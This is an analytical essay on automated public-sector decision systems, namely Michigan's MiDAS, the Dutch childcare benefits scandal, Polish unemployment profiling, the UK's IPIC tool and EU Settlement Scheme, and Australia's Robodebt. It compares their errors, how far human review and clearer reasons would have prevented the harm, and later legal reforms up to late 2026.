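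Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud in the agency's name without an employee reviewing it. According to the claimants in *Cahoo*, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). Some people had missed the appeal deadline because the notice was inadequate.

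The error rates reported for MiDAS vary because they cover different cases. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) clarified that this rate applied to cases the computer had decided. IEEE Spectrum later gave figures for the full review. The agency had wrongly found fraud in 85% of 40,195 cases that the software decided alone and in 44% of 22,589 cases with some human involvement, or about 44,000 cases in total. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a "92% error rate" based on appeals, only 8% of which ended with a finding of fraud. That figure is weaker because people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't.

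Lawyers, local journalists and the state's auditor exposed the problem. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state settled the case for $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The riskiest applications went to officials, who could ask for documents, stop the payments and demand earlier ones back.

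An official therefore made the decision, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no information about why an application had scored high. Many parents got repeated requests for proof without learning which document was missing, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

A small mistake could be ruinous because the administration read the law as all or nothing. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, she could lose the allowance for the whole year and owe tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Nobody has established how many of them the model selected. In the best-known group of cases, in 2014, officials stopped parents' allowances without needing a score from the model, because they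 suspected the childminding agency those parents used.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of those parents, fought the decisions for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the administration in 2017, and journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which found that the administration had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also blamed parliament for writing a harsh statute and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found the use of nationality in the risk model unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

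### Poland's three categories

Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories. It used 24 pieces of information, including the person's age, education, disability and time out of work, along with answers to an adviser's questions, to score how far someone was from finding a job and how ready they were to take one. People in the third category, about a third of those profiled, qualified for very few of the programmes on offer.

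Advisers formally assigned each job seeker's category but changed the software's choice in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Advisers may have disagreed with the software more often than that, since they could also have entered different answers. Job seekers learned their category but not how the software had scored them, and they had no proper way to appeal. The ministry kept the scoring secret until Panoptykon went to court for it.

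No audit counted how many people ended up in the wrong category, and it isn't obvious what the right category would have been. The human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which held in June 2018 that the rules on what data job centres collected for profiling should have been in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The state audit office also criticised the profiling as ineffective, and parliament abolished it in 2019.

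### The Home Office's list of cases

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to help decide which cases immigration officers should work on next. It draws on data that can include ethnicity, health and criminal convictions, and recommends actions such as steps towards removing someone from the country. An officer reviews each recommendation.

Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from training manuals and other documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, after a long dispute over its freedom of information request. According to the manuals, an officer can accept a recommendation with a click but must give a written explanation to reject one. Spain's regulator would count that as pressure on the reviewer. The people concerned don't learn that the tool recommended action in their case. The Home Office replied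 that IPIC follows rules, helps staff manage their work and makes no decisions itself.

The documents don't include an error rate or a number of people harmed, and no court or inquiry has examined IPIC as closely as Robodebt. An earlier Home Office tool marked visa applications green, amber or red partly by nationality, and the chief inspector of immigration warned in 2017 that it might in effect be making the decisions. When campaigners challenged it in court in 2020, the Home Office withdrew it before the case was heard. IPIC's design gives good grounds for suspicion, but the public evidence doesn't prove that it has been a disaster like Robodebt.

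### What would have prevented the harm?

| System | Main fault | Would a careful reviewer have prevented the harm? | Would a clear reason have prevented it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unlawful rule, and usually nobody checked | Only by obtaining pay records or refusing to apply the rule | In some cases | Strong |
| MiDAS | Nobody checked | In many cases | In many cases, if it had arrived in time | Strong on the errors, moderate on the remedy |
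| Dutch childcare benefits | Harsh reading of the law, biased selection | Not while courts upheld that reading | Where only a document was missing | Strong on the law, weak on the model's share of the harm |
| Polish profiling | Reviewers seldom departed from the result | Possibly, with more time and support | Possibly | Weak on the harm |
| IPIC | Accepting is easier than rejecting | Unknown | Unknown | Documents about the design only |

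People often cite Robodebt as proof that a human must decide. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission concluded that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm, which gives that view some support. The Australian Academy of the Humanities, however, argues that staff following the same procedures could have made the same miscalculations, though more slowly and perhaps with more room for people to object.

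Direct evidence supports the Academy's view. From July 2015, before the software was ready, the department had staff investigate 100,000 discrepancies by hand using the same approach. An official who divided annual earnings by 26 got the same wrong answer as the computer. The older process protected people mainly because an officer could ask an employer what somebody had earned in a given fortnight. The department could have kept that step and automated most of the rest. It would then have had to pursue far fewer people, which suggests that the slowness of human work was also a safeguard, though nobody had designed it as one.

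Even an independent reviewer missed the system's central fault, which was that calculating debts from averaged income was unlawful. In 2017, Glenn examined the system's rules and was satisfied that its debts were accurate on the information the department held. He saw that averaging could overstate a debt when someone's income fluctuated, and recommended that letters explain this. But he focused on whether the system was usable and fair to deal with, and accepted averages when better data was missing. Clearer letters would have helped people who still had their payslips, but everyone else would still have had a debt based on the unlawful calculation.

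An explanation is more useful if the person who receives it can use it to get a result that binds the office. Some Australians understood the income averaging, appealed and won, but the department cancelled their debts without changing the method. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so the next person couldn't cite them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important social security decisions and that the agency have a system for bringing them to the attention of senior staff. These reforms address what went wrong more directly than requiring an official to sign each debt.

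In Michigan, by contrast, the lack of a human reviewer mattered a great deal. Fraud requires intent, and two conflicting wage figures can't show what anyone intended, so somebody had to ask. The lower error rate in cases that involved staff fits this, but it doesn't measure the effect of involving them, because the agency didn't divide cases between staff and software at random. Staff oversight was also poor, since 44% of the fraud accusations in those cases were wrong. This roughly matches the experiments on reviewers, in which people with little to check catch only some of the machine's mistakes.

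The Dutch case is harder to classify. A reviewer who knew why the model had flagged an application might have noticed that nationality had played a part. But when a receipt was missing from a parent's file, a conscientious official who followed the administration's reading of the law would have demanded the whole year's allowance back. Judges, who had plenty of time, full files and the power to overrule the administration, mostly upheld such demands for years. A letter stating exactly which receipt was missing could have helped parents who still had it. Only a different rule would have helped parents who really had paid slightly too little.

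Polish advisers almost never overrode the result. Inattention or fear is the more likely explanation, because the European Data Protection Supervisor describes overloaded advisers and managers who discouraged overrides. The low override rate alone doesn't prove inattentive review, and it doesn't show how many job seekers would have done better in another category.

### Tax records used in people's favour

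One of the better examples of automation also came from the Home Office. After the UK voted to leave the EU, millions of EU citizens living there had to apply to the EU Settlement Scheme for permission to stay. Anyone who had lived in the country for five years could normally get permanent status. Software checked the applicant's national insurance number against tax and benefit records and worked out how much of the five years those records covered.

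If the records covered all five years, the applicant needed no other proof of residence. If they had gaps, the applicant could upload documents such as bank statements or a tenancy agreement. Caseworkers made the decisions, and the scheme's rules did not let the software refuse anyone because of a gap. In a trial it reported on in January 2019, the Home Office decided about 27,000 applications, 69% of them within three working days, and refused none. An older route to a similar status had involved an 85-page form and a wait of up to six months.

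These results make the scheme look somewhat better than it was. The trial was mainly for people who worked in universities, health and social care, most of whom have complete tax records. Carers and people paid in cash don't, and the software didn't check child benefit, which mostly goes to women. The trial also had no comparison group. Still, the check applied the same test to everyone, and it clearly saved people with complete records a lot of paperwork.

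Robodebt also relied on tax data. Five years of tax records are good evidence that someone lived in the UK for five years, but an annual total is poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. When data was missing, the British applicant had to supply a document, whereas the Australian department guessed the missing figure and sent the person a bill. In January 2025 the Home Office began using similar checks to give some people permanent status without a new application.

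### What governments have changed

Michigan changed its law after the MiDAS scandal. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency may no longer find that someone committed fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted intentionally. The rule is well aimed because it requires a person to judge intent, which the software couldn't do. In 2023 the agency announced that it would replace MiDAS, which its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) calls antiquated.

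The Netherlands added a hardship clause to its law on allowances and offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. In 2023 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) began coordinating the supervision of algorithms. British government departments must now publish records of many of the algorithmic tools they use, although exemptions let them withhold some details. The last two changes make it easier for outsiders to learn that a tool exists, but they don't give affected people the reasons for a decision.

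Australia has promised the broadest reform but has been slow to deliver it. In July 2023, the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people should have a clear way to seek a review, departments should explain on their websites in plain language how their automation works, and experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. If experts had been able to read Robodebt's rules in 2015, one of them would probably have spotted the averaging within a day. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

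The government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint release by Rowland, Wells and other ministers, listed the framework among their priorities for AI safety and said the Attorney-General would develop it to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. The release gives no date or draft law, so three years after the inquiry the government had still only committed to developing the framework.

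Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and strengthen human control over high-risk uses. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, and would not itself authorise any automation. That last provision is sensible, because Robodebt had no proper legal basis. At the end of November the bill was still before parliament, and private members' bills seldom pass without the government's support.

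According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), an algorithm decided funding for older people's care for most of a year, and staff could not override it. After pressure from the Senate, the government allowed staff to correct results, but only those that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney is campaigning for the bill and has an interest in making the problem sound bad. Even so, the rule excludes doubtful cases, where human judgment would be most useful.

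Some smaller controls already exist. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal laws, says officials who want to automate a decision should expect Senate committees to ask whether it involves discretion and whether software would apply fixed criteria too rigidly. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions with significant effects that their programs are used in, and the kinds of personal information the programs use. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this may apply even where a person makes the final decision, which closes a gap that European law leaves open. But a privacy policy gives only a model-level explanation, so it wouldn't tell Marta about the duplicated wages.

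Meanwhile, the government is going back to automated penalties. Under the targeted compliance framework, people on unemployment benefits can lose payments if they don't meet requirements such as applying for jobs. The government began suspending the most severe penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to apply the law correctly. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that the suspended penalties would resume, with software changes and better staff training (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Welfare advocates object that the government hasn't shown that it has fixed the unlawful decisions. The law that was supposed to prevent another Robodebt doesn't exist yet.
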